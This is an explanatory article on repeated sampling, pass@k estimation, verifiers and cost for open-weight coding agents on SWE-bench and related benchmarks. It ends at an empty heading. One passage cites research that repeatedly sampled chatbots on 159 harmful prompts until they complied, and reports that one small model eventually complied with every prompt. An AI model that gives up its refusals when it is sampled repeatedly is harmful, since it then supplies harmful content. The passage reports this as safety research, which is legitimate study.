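# Repeated sampling, verifiers and local inference in open-weight AI agents

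## How repeated attempts are counted and how one is chosen

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same task many times, each time from scratch, and keeping one of the results. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that fails on one try may succeed on another. Researchers have used the method on mathematics problems, programming contests and repairs to real software.

Repeated sampling is particularly relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service, which charges for use and can refuse a customer. An open-weight model also allows local inference, which means running the model on hardware the user controls, so that nobody else decides how many attempts it gets.

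### One bug report, ten attempts

Suppose the maintainer of a small calendar library receives a bug report saying that adding one month to 31 January crashes the program. She gives the report and the code to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a shell or a file editor. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory of earlier steps. It can be as simple as the loop described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, in which the model takes an action, sees the output and acts again, with a reminder after each turn of how much text it may still read and write.

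An attempt is one whole run of the agent. For example, the agent opens some files, reproduces a crash, edits a function and finishes with a patch, a file listing the lines to change. If it edits the function, sees the crash again and edits it once more, that is still the same attempt. Papers also call an attempt a sample, a rollout or a trajectory. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts this way, treating the entire exchange between model and scaffold as one attempt.

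The maintainer now restores the code to its original state and restarts the agent, ten times in all. She can do this because the task is resettable, meaning it can restart from the same state after a failure. A copy of a code repository can be fully reset, but a live server that locks an account after three wrong passwords can't.

Ten attempts give the maintainer ten patches. Each patch is a candidate, meaning an answer to be checked. One attempt can also yield several candidates, as when an agent looking for a crash writes a dozen input files. Suppose two of the patches are right and move the date to the last day of February, while most of the others stop the crash but return a wrong date. The agent can fix this bug, in the sense that some attempt did. But whether the library gets fixed depends on whether the maintainer can tell the two good patches from the eight bad ones. For that she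 needs a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this situation into a benchmark of 2,294 tasks. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

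In each task, the model receives the text of an issue, averaging 195 words, and a snapshot of the code, averaging 438,000 lines, and must return a patch. The human-written reference fix, called the gold patch, averages only 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to make the change. The benchmark's software applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests: those that the gold patch turned from failing to passing, and regression tests, which passed before and must still pass. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. The model never sees these tests. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no agent tools and worked from files that a search program had selected.

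The tests that reveal the bug come from the pull request that fixed it, so they did not exist when the bug was reported. Our maintainer has her regression tests, but no test for the new behaviour unless she or the agent writes one.

SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained. SWE-bench's selection criteria require a gold patch that edits a single file and an issue with at least 40 words and no images or outside links. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to each, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

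*SWE-bench Verified* is of little use for ranking new models in late 2026. On September 1, 2026, the leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI itself had stopped using SWE-bench Verified by then. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it uses any other name. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce gold patches or details of task descriptions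 from memory.

Together, the two findings make the top scores look odd. OpenAI called the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks on the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh, or some of the tests have since been repaired. Otherwise, the model had memorized fixes or guessed unstated details well.

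OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Labs still publish SWE-bench scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to the launch notes of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which report such scores with footnotes about memorization. Researchers who build agents also still use Verified. One example is *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which presents an open-weight system for software repair.

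These flaws do less damage to studies of repeated sampling, because an experiment that compares one attempt with fifty, using the same model and tasks, has the same memorized fixes and bad tests on both sides. The flaws do not cancel entirely, though. When a hidden test requires a name that the task never states, fifty attempts give the model more chances to guess it, and the resulting gain in score is worth nothing to a user. Extra attempts also have almost no room to improve the score of a model that already reaches 97%, so the informative experiments on these subsets use weaker models.

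Single-attempt scores also need to be compared with care, because the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists simple agents next to systems that make several attempts and review them before submitting one.

### Coverage and the pass@k formula

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In coding work its usual name is pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to make exactly $k$ attempts at every task and count the tasks with a success, but then a single lucky run can flip a task from unsolved to solved, and the figure jumps about from one experiment to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, made more attempts than they needed and calculated what a random $k$ of them would have achieved. With $N$ attempts at a task, of which $c$ are correct, the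 estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

averaged over all tasks. The lower binomial coefficient counts the ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $N$. The upper one counts the ways to pick $k$ that are all wrong. Their ratio is the chance that a random handful contains no success.

For the calendar bug, $N = 10$ and $c = 2$. With $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three patches from the ten and 56 ways to choose three from the eight bad ones, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 0.53. Drawing the patches one at a time gives the same result, since the chance that all three are bad is $8/10 \times 7/9 \times 6/8$, or 0.47. The estimate reaches 1 at $k = 9$, because only eight patches are bad and any nine must include a good one.

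The binomial formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the experiment. It needs at least $k$ attempts per task, and Chen and colleagues made 200 to report results up to $k = 100$. They also showed that a simpler estimate, which uses the observed success rate, here 0.2, to compute $1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 0.49$, is biased downward. This estimate in effect puts each patch back before drawing the next, so it can draw the same failure twice. If one of ten attempts succeeds, for example, it gives a pass@10 of 0.65, even though those ten attempts include a success.

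All this assumes that the attempts differ. Variation is usually controlled by temperature, a setting that determines how often the model picks a less likely next word. For one of the Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More randomness makes the average attempt worse but the attempts more varied, and coverage requires only one of them to succeed. So a pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may come from different temperatures.

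### When tasks differ in difficulty

The expression $1-(1-p)^k$ is much more misleading when applied to a whole benchmark. It is exact for a single task with a known success rate $p$ and independent attempts, but when $p$ is the average success rate over a set of tasks, it can greatly overestimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or 96%, of them at least once. Iyengar calculated that the share would be 61%, using success rates that researchers had measured for each problem.

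Two hypothetical problems show why coverage is 35 points lower than the shortcut predicts. Suppose the model solves the first on 54% of attempts and never solves the second, so the average is again 27%. Ten attempts will almost certainly solve the first problem and will never solve the second, so coverage is 50%. The extra attempts at the first problem mostly produce more correct answers, which add nothing to coverage. In general, for a given average, any spread in difficulty makes coverage lower than the shortcut predicts.

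The real problems follow this pattern, with the model almost never solving 44 of the 128 in the sample. The other 84 make up 66% of the set, so with coverage of 61%, ten attempts had solved most of the problems within easy reach. Many more attempts can still solve some of the harder ones. On MATH, Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 82.9% for the same model at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000.

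Switching models has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. Coding agents show the same pattern. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar collected failed the same 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, though faulty tests may account for some of these failures.

Predicting the results of ten or a hundred attempts therefore requires the success counts for each task, not just a success rate per attempt.

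### From coverage to a submitted answer

Coverage assumes that somebody recognises the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues put it openly: pass@k is the score when "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" picks the best sample. A user normally has to submit one answer. Best-of-n, also written best@k, is the stricter measure: a verifier picks one of the $n$ attempts, and only that one counts. Iyengar writes it as a product,

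$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists}).$$

For the calendar bug, the first factor is 1 because two of the ten patches are good. If the maintainer picks a patch at random, the second factor is 0.2, so making ten attempts gives her no advantage over making one.

The second factor can be small in practice. A version of Codex trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems in one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues also tested choosing one of the programs for each problem without running the tests, by taking the one the model rated most probable per word fragment. This solved 44.5% of the problems, a gain of 6.8 percentage points over a single attempt, compared with the 39.8 points gained when any correct program among the 100 counted.

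There are three common ways to do better than a blind pick:

- Running tests. The user executes each patch against the project's existing tests, or against new ones that a person or a model has written, and discards those that fail.
- Majority vote. The user submits the most frequent final answer. This suits problems that end in a number and is awkward for patches, since two correct patches rarely match line for line.
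- A learned verifier, which is a model trained to score attempts by how likely they are to be correct. The user submits the one with the highest score.

Voting fails on problems the model rarely solves, which is where repeated sampling is supposed to help most. If the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts, it loses the vote however many attempts are made. A learned verifier can choose a rare answer, but the one that Brown and colleagues tried, a general-purpose reward model, did little better than voting. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage by more than 15 points, but the best improvement from voting, the reward model or a vote weighted by its scores was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

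A perfect verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one. With one, best-of-n equals coverage. A proof checker comes close for formal mathematics, as long as the formal statement matches what its author meant. In benchmark results, "perfect verifier" usually means the benchmark's own hidden grading, which is only assumed to be perfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks have flaky tests, which can pass a patch on one run and fail it on another. OpenAI's human reviewers judged that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. A wrong answer that a verifier accepts is a false positive, and more attempts give the verifier more chances to produce one.

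## DeepSeek-Coder-V2 given 250 attempts at each SWE-bench Lite issue

In a July 2024 paper, Brown and colleagues gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with at least one of its 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, CodeStory Aide, solved 43% using two stronger closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the later research on repeated sampling builds on this paper or on the data its team published.

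### Running the attempts

The team used Meta's Llama 3 models for most of its measurements, but a SWE-bench issue and the code around it are too long for those models' context windows, so it used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for this benchmark. The scaffold was Moatless Tools, an open-source library that guides a model through defined stages and lets it search a repository by meaning and edit files. The team modified neither the model nor the scaffold.

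Each attempt started without any information from earlier ones. The team chose a temperature of 1.6, a very high setting, after trying four between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 of the issues. High temperatures tend to make a single attempt less likely to succeed, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2 might have solved more than 15.9% of the issues in one try at a lower setting, and the rise to 56% may overstate the benefit of repeated attempts.

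### What the 56% measures

The 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. Someone fixing a new bug does not have those tests. They would have to choose among up to 250 patches, of which perhaps three are good, using the project's existing tests, which a bad patch may also pass.

For most bug reports, higher coverage does not translate directly into better performance, although the abstract of Brown and colleagues' paper says it does in coding and formal proofs, where software can check the answers. The claim is right for formal proofs, because anyone who writes one can run the proof checker. It is nearly right for someone translating a program into another programming language, who can compare the outputs of the old and new versions.

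In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, a master's thesis that reworks the same results, Brown (2025) explains more clearly that the model cannot see the unit tests while it works on an issue, so a system needs some way to choose among its patches. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the same reason for choosing among patches in its follow-up system, CodeMonkeys, which has to settle on one.

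### Comparing 250 attempts with one

DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 56% counts an issue as solved if any of 250 patches was correct, while CodeStory Aide's 43% counts only the single patch it submitted for each issue without seeing the hidden tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show which tool a developer should have used in 2024, but it is reasonable evidence about whether a weak model can produce correct fixes that a single attempt rarely finds.

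Stronger models would presumably also gain from more attempts, but Brown and colleagues report only single attempts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffolds differ too. In Moatless Tools, GPT-4o solved 24% of the issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%, while CodeStory Aide solved 43% using both models. A good part of that 43% must have come from how CodeStory Aide used the models, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 might also have started higher in a better scaffold. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at one attempt and at 250, since only the number of attempts changes.

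The lead over single-attempt systems soon shrank from 13 points to one, or about three issues out of 300. In the thesis, Brown compares the 56% with a newer system, Isoform, which solved 55%.

### What the attempts cost

Brown and colleagues also compared costs, running all three models in Moatless Tools at the prices that providers charged in June 2024.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost per attempt | Cost for 300 issues |
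|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $0.0072 | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $0.13 | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $0.17 | $51 |

Five DeepSeek attempts cost less than a third as much as one attempt by either closed model and solved more issues. But the 29.62% solve rate again relies on the hidden tests to find the right patch. Without them, a user would have to choose correctly on 90% of the issues where at least one of the five patches was good to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 81% to match GPT-4o. Choosing at random would solve 15.9% of all issues, the same as a single attempt.

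The table stops at five attempts. Making 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues takes 75,000 attempts, which cost $540 at $0.0072 each. The first five attempts per issue cover about 89 issues, at 12 cents per issue covered. The other 245 attempts per issue cost $529 and cover 79 more issues, at about $6.70 each. That is still cheaper than a programmer's time if nobody has to read all 75,000 patches. For $540, one could instead have made nearly 14 attempts per issue with GPT-4o, or ten with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

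### A formula for the curve

Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts on all five benchmarks that Brown and colleagues used. For most models and tasks, they found that a simple formula, which they call an exponentiated power law, describes the curve well:

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $k$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are negative constants fitted to the data. At $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c = e^{a}$, so $a$ is the logarithm of the single-attempt score. The constant $b$ determines how quickly coverage rises as $k$ increases.

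The two published endpoints are enough for a rough fit to the SWE-bench Lite result. From 15.9% at one attempt, $a = \ln 0.159 \approx -1.84$. From 56% at 250 attempts,

$$b = \frac{\ln(\ln 0.56 / \ln 0.159)}{\ln 250} \approx -0.21.$$

At five attempts this gives $\exp(-1.84 \times 5^{-0.21})$, or about 27%, which is less than three percentage points below the measured 29.6%. The curve was fitted only to the results at 1 and 250 attempts.

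The same fit predicts that 1,000 attempts per issue, four times as many, would raise coverage to about 65%. Reaching 90% would take more than 800,000 attempts per issue and cost nearly $2 million at the 2024 price. The formula also approaches 100% as $k$ grows, which cannot be right if an issue's tests reject every reasonable patch.

It also lets us guess at the missing comparison with GPT-4o. If that model's coverage rose from 24% with the same exponent, 14 attempts per issue would bring it to about 44%, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would still have higher coverage for the same $540. This is a weak guess, because Brown and colleagues found that curves matched in shape only among models of the same family.

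In the thesis, Brown tested how well the formula forecasts coverage. Fitted to coverage at up to 100 attempts, it predicted coverage at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 2.5 percentage points, excluding one benchmark of formal proofs, where the forecast for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was off by 19 points. Forecasting from each problem's estimated success rate instead would treat any problem with no success in the sample as impossible, because its estimated rate would be zero.

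### Why coverage rises so slowly

The formula is puzzling because coverage of a whole benchmark rises far more slowly than the chance of solving a single task. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that it stays unsolved after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of difficulty among tasks. They examined Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia, a family of small open-weight models, on each of the 128 MATH problems. They also examined repeated attempts to get well-known chatbots to answer each of 159 harmful prompts. Every problem and prompt followed the fast, exponential pattern, and the slow pattern appeared only in the average.

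An idealised benchmark shows how this can happen. Suppose the success rates of its tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every task had the average success rate of 0.5, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%. On the mixed benchmark, the easy tasks are solved almost immediately. After $k$ attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have a success rate below roughly $1/k$, so further progress depends on how many tasks are that hard.

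Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that near $p = 0$ the density of success rates behaves like $C p^{\beta-1}$, where $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so for large $k$ the unsolved share is approximately

$$\int_0^\infty C p^{\beta-1} e^{-kp} \, dp = C\,\Gamma(\beta)\, k^{-\beta},$$

where $\Gamma(\beta)$, the gamma function, is just a number once $\beta$ is known. When coverage is close to 1, the unsolved share nearly equals $-\ln c$, and the result has the same form as Brown and colleagues' formula, with $b = -\beta$. The proof also runs the other way. Under mild conditions, a curve of this form at large $k$ implies a density of this form near zero.

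Taken literally, the fitted value of 0.21 for SWE-bench Lite would mean a very long tail of hard issues. Of every hundred issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solves in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, it would solve about 62 in fewer than 1 in 1,000. This is only suggestive, because the theorem describes the far end of the curve and 56% is a long way from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not analyse the SWE-bench attempts, and Brown and colleagues' public data set does not include them.

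Llama 3 8B, an exception among the chatbots, supports the explanation. It complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

The explanation also accounts for the similar curves that Brown and colleagues found within a model family. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, these curves have about the same slope but start at different heights. For hard tasks, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so a model with ten times the success rate on each one needs a tenth of the attempts to achieve the same result. This shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

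The exponent therefore depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish a neat power law than a messy curve. A company's own backlog of bugs could follow a quite different curve. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), derived a power law from assumptions about memorization, and its predictions matched the coverage of a simple generative model.

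### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

A long tail of hard tasks makes forecasting difficult. A model might solve one task once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000. In 16 attempts, it will almost certainly solve neither. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second.

Singh and Singh (2026) showed in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that $n$ attempts per task generally cannot determine coverage at more than $n$ attempts, however many tasks of the same kind one adds. Using Brown and colleagues' data on mathematics and programming problems, they calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per task. The largest such rate was 1.5 times the smallest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the smallest in the worst.

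Forecasters therefore have to assume something about the tasks they have not yet seen a model solve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the usual method, fitting a straight line to coverage on logarithmic axes, forecasts poorly. Its data points are not independent because they all come from the same attempts, and the early part of a curve may follow a different trend from the later part. They instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and spend most of the attempts on the hardest tasks. Their method predicted coverage better than earlier ones in their tests, but the beta distribution is still an assumption. In one of Singh and Singh's comparisons, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, a forecast of this type understated the remaining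 failures by a factor of at least 85.

With 250 attempts per issue, Brown and colleagues could extrapolate much more reliably than someone with 16. But the 65% calculated above for 1,000 attempts is still a guess about issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did not solve in any of those 250 attempts.

### Unreliable tests

Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 34 of the issues (11.3%), 25 of them from the web framework Django. These tests can also pass a bad patch by luck. For 30 of the 34 issues, the tests gave inconsistent results even on the gold patch.

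Two of the issues involve Python sets, collections whose elements have no fixed order. The gold patches put the elements in order and pass reliably. Some of the model's patches don't, so they pass only when the elements happen to come out in the expected order.

The team ran the tests 11 times on every patch for these 34 issues and took the majority result. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A patch that passes 30% of the time would still pass the majority vote about 8% of the time, so ten such patches would have a better than even chance of producing at least one false success.

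The headline result does not depend on these issues. Brown and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the analysis on the other 266. With 56% coverage, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved about 168 issues. Even if these included all 34 unreliable ones and every one was a false success, the model would still have solved about 134 of the remaining 266, or 50%.

### Small models on programming contests

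CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, gives better evidence of how much repeated sampling can help a weak model. The model writes a complete Python program in one go, with no scaffold, and the program is checked against hidden examples of inputs and outputs. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 problems.

The solve rate of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. That is more than a 300-fold increase, but 7.1% is only ten of the 140 problems. Even the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140, by Singh and Singh's count.

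The eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each wrote 1.4 million programs, and none passed. Each model's average success rate is therefore very likely below one in 450,000. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some chance will eventually write every correct program, like the proverbial monkeys at typewriters that gave the paper its title. But the experiment can't estimate how many attempts Pythia would need on these problems.

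Yet Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models in the family, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models saw too little code in training. Another likely reason for the gap is that a MATH problem needs only a correct final answer, which a model can guess more easily than a working program. In the thesis, Brown checked for such guessing by reading about 60 correct answers from two Llama 3 models to problems that they solved less than 10% of the time. Only a third of those answers rested on sound reasoning. High coverage on mathematics may therefore be a poor predictor of coverage on code.

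CodeContests also has faulty tests, which mostly err by rejecting correct programs. Some problems allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, so more attempts also help a model produce the particular output the tests require. Of the 122 problems that come with Python solutions known to be correct, 35 have at least one such solution that fails the tests.

The task determines whether many attempts by a small model beat fewer attempts by a large one. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct the same amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations. The small model solved more problems in at least one attempt on both mathematics sets and on the formal proofs, but the large model almost always did better on CodeContests. Single-attempt scores alone would not have been enough to choose between them for local inference.

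### Single attempts by open models in 2026

Open-weight models now score much higher than they did in 2024. In early 2026, the open-weight models MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 solved 75.8%, 72.8% and 71.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to a leaderboard chart on software developer Simon Willison's blog. By June, Steel.dev listed Kimi K2.6 at 80.2%, and in September DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the 96.4% mentioned earlier. Verified is a different subset from Lite, and memorized fixes inflate some of these scores, but neither could explain a gap this wide from 15.9%. Models also do well on code outside SWE-bench. Ruby on Rails (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3 passed 90% of its runs on a set of tasks for that web framework, and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 65%.

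Extra attempts still help models, especially weaker ones. SWE-rebench (2026) is a leaderboard that uses recent GitHub issues, which models are less likely to have memorized, and gives each model five attempts at each issue. The figures below are for 57 tasks from February 2026.

| Model | One attempt | Any of five attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 65.3% | 70.2% | $1.12 |
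| GLM-5.1 | 62.7% | 71.9% | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 73.7% | $0.75 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 38.9% | 63.2% | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.3% | 47.4% | $0.19 |

Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, shows the same pattern as the 2024 cost table. Five attempts cost $0.65 per task and cover about as many tasks as one attempt by GLM-5.1, which costs $0.76. As before, this assumes that the hidden tests are used to choose the patch.

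DeepSeek-V3.2 also costs about a hundred times as much per attempt as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did in Moatless Tools, because it uses about 84 turns and three million tokens (word fragments) per task. At that price, 250 attempts at each of 300 issues would cost about $56,000.

The two strongest models in the table of results for one and five attempts differ mainly in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 34 of them every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 at least once but only 24 every time, so a user with one attempt might or might not get a working patch on 18 tasks, compared with six for Claude Opus 4.6.

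## CodeMonkeys and selection by generated tests

DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite is useful only to someone who can identify the correct patches. In January 2025, members of the same research team released CodeMonkeys, a system that makes ten attempts at each issue and submits one patch. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeMonkeys* that the system solved 57.4% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. At least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8% of the issues, so on 62 issues the system had a correct patch but submitted a wrong one.

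These results come from a closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did everything except a first pass through the code.

### From a bug report to ten patches

Most SWE-bench repositories are too long for Claude to read at once. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct therefore reads every Python file outside the test directories, almost three million tokens per issue on average, and marks and summarises the relevant ones. Claude ranks these files by importance three times, and the system averages the rankings because Claude's answers vary. The top files, up to 128,000 tokens in total, go into the prompt.

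For 92.6% of the issues, the prompt then contains every file that the gold patch edits. All ten attempts use the same files, which saves money, but if a necessary file is missing, further attempts will probably fail too.

Each attempt has two loops. In the first, Claude uses only the issue to write a script that reproduces the bug. The script must exit with code 0 if the bug is fixed and code 2 if it isn't. Claude then gets the result of running the script on the unpatched code, and either rewrites the script or approves it.

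In the second loop, Claude also gets the relevant files and writes a patch. It receives the script's output with and without the patch, and can then rewrite the patch, rewrite the script or approve both. The script may need rewriting because a broken one may report the bug whatever the code does, which can't be detected until there is a patch to test. Each loop allows at most eight replies from the model.

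A user with a larger budget can allow more replies per attempt or make more attempts. Ehrlich and colleagues found that, beyond the first few replies and attempts, settings with similar costs had similar coverage. For the same money, longer attempts leave fewer patches to choose from. A longer limit also doesn't help once Claude has approved a wrong patch, because the loop ends there, whereas a new attempt starts from scratch.

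### Choosing one patch

The simplest way to choose is a vote by the tests. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and takes the patch that passes the most. Alternatively, Claude can read the patches and pick one. CodeMonkeys combines the two: the vote narrows the field to three patches, and Claude then writes further tests to tell them apart, sees how each patch does, and picks one. Brown gives the score of each method in the thesis:

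| Method of choosing | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.8% |
| Claude reads all ten patches and picks | 52.0% |
| Vote by the generated tests | 53.0% |
| Vote narrows to three, Claude picks | 55.6% |
| Vote narrows to three, Claude writes more tests and picks | 57.4% |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 69.8% |

The full method recovers 11.6 of the 24 points between a random pick and a perfect one. The vote alone recovers 7.2.

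Choosing a correct patch was also fairly easy. A random pick solves 45.8% of all issues, so on the issues with at least one correct patch, about 66% of the patches must have been correct on average. CodeMonkeys raised the chance of a correct pick on those issues to 82%. Choosing correctly would be much harder if only three of 250 patches were good, and these results are little evidence of how well generated tests would work in that case.

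The method recovered less of the possible gain when the patches came from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled CodeMonkeys' own submissions with those of the four leading systems on the leaderboard, which gave five patches per issue and 80.8% coverage. The method solved 66.2% of issues, compared with 60.9% for a random pick and 62.8% for the best single system. That is about a quarter of the possible gain over a random pick. Perhaps the wrong patches were more convincing because each system had already chosen its best patch.

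### A vote with one wrong test

The calendar bug, a crash when adding one month to 31 January, shows how a vote can survive a wrong test. Suppose three attempts produce these patches:

- Patch A returns the last day of February, as it should.
- Patch B lets the extra days run over, so 31 January 2025 becomes 3 March.
- Patch C always falls back to the 28th, even in a leap year.

The model has also written four tests, and the fourth expects the wrong date.

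| Generated test | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 31 January 2025 plus a month does not crash | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. 31 January 2025 gives 28 February | pass | fail | pass |
| 3. 31 January 2024 gives 29 February | pass | fail | fail |
| 4. 31 January 2025 gives 3 March (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Patch A wins, although it fails the wrong test.

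Suppose tests 2 and 3 are replaced with weaker ones that check only that adding a month to 31 March and to 31 May does not crash. Both are valid tests and fail on the original code, but all three patches pass them. Patch B now passes four tests and the other two patches pass three, so B wins. The single wrong test now decides the vote because the correct tests no longer separate the patches.

Ties are another problem. If test 3 used 2023, which is not a leap year, A and C would each pass three tests. CodeMonkeys' last step can help here, since Claude can compare the two patches, notice the hard-coded 28 and write a test for 2024.

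A wrong test is also likely to come with a wrong patch that passes it. Claude revises the test script and the patch together until it approves both, so both can reflect the same misreading of the issue. One such pair among ten does little harm, but if most attempts misread the issue in the same way, their patches will pass more of the tests than the correct patch does.

### The cost of each stage

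The whole run cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per issue.

| Stage | Cost for 500 issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen reads the code | $334 | 14.6% |
| Claude ranks the files | $20 | 0.9% |
| Claude writes tests | $440 | 19.2% |
| Claude writes patches | $1,366 | 59.6% |
| Claude makes the final selection | $132 | 5.8% |

The team ran Qwen on its own server with eight L40S graphics cards. The $334 is the estimated cost of renting such a server for 40.5 hours, assuming it runs at 20% of its theoretical speed. Repeating this scan for each attempt would cost over $3,300, making it the most expensive stage.

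A single attempt per issue would have cost roughly $535 in total and solved about 229 issues. That cost includes the full cost of finding the files and a tenth of the cost of writing tests and patches. Ten attempts and the final selection solved 287 issues, so each of the 58 additional issues cost about $30. With a perfect verifier, the same patches would have solved 120 more issues than a single attempt, at about $14 each.

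### DeepSeek-V3 on 100 issues

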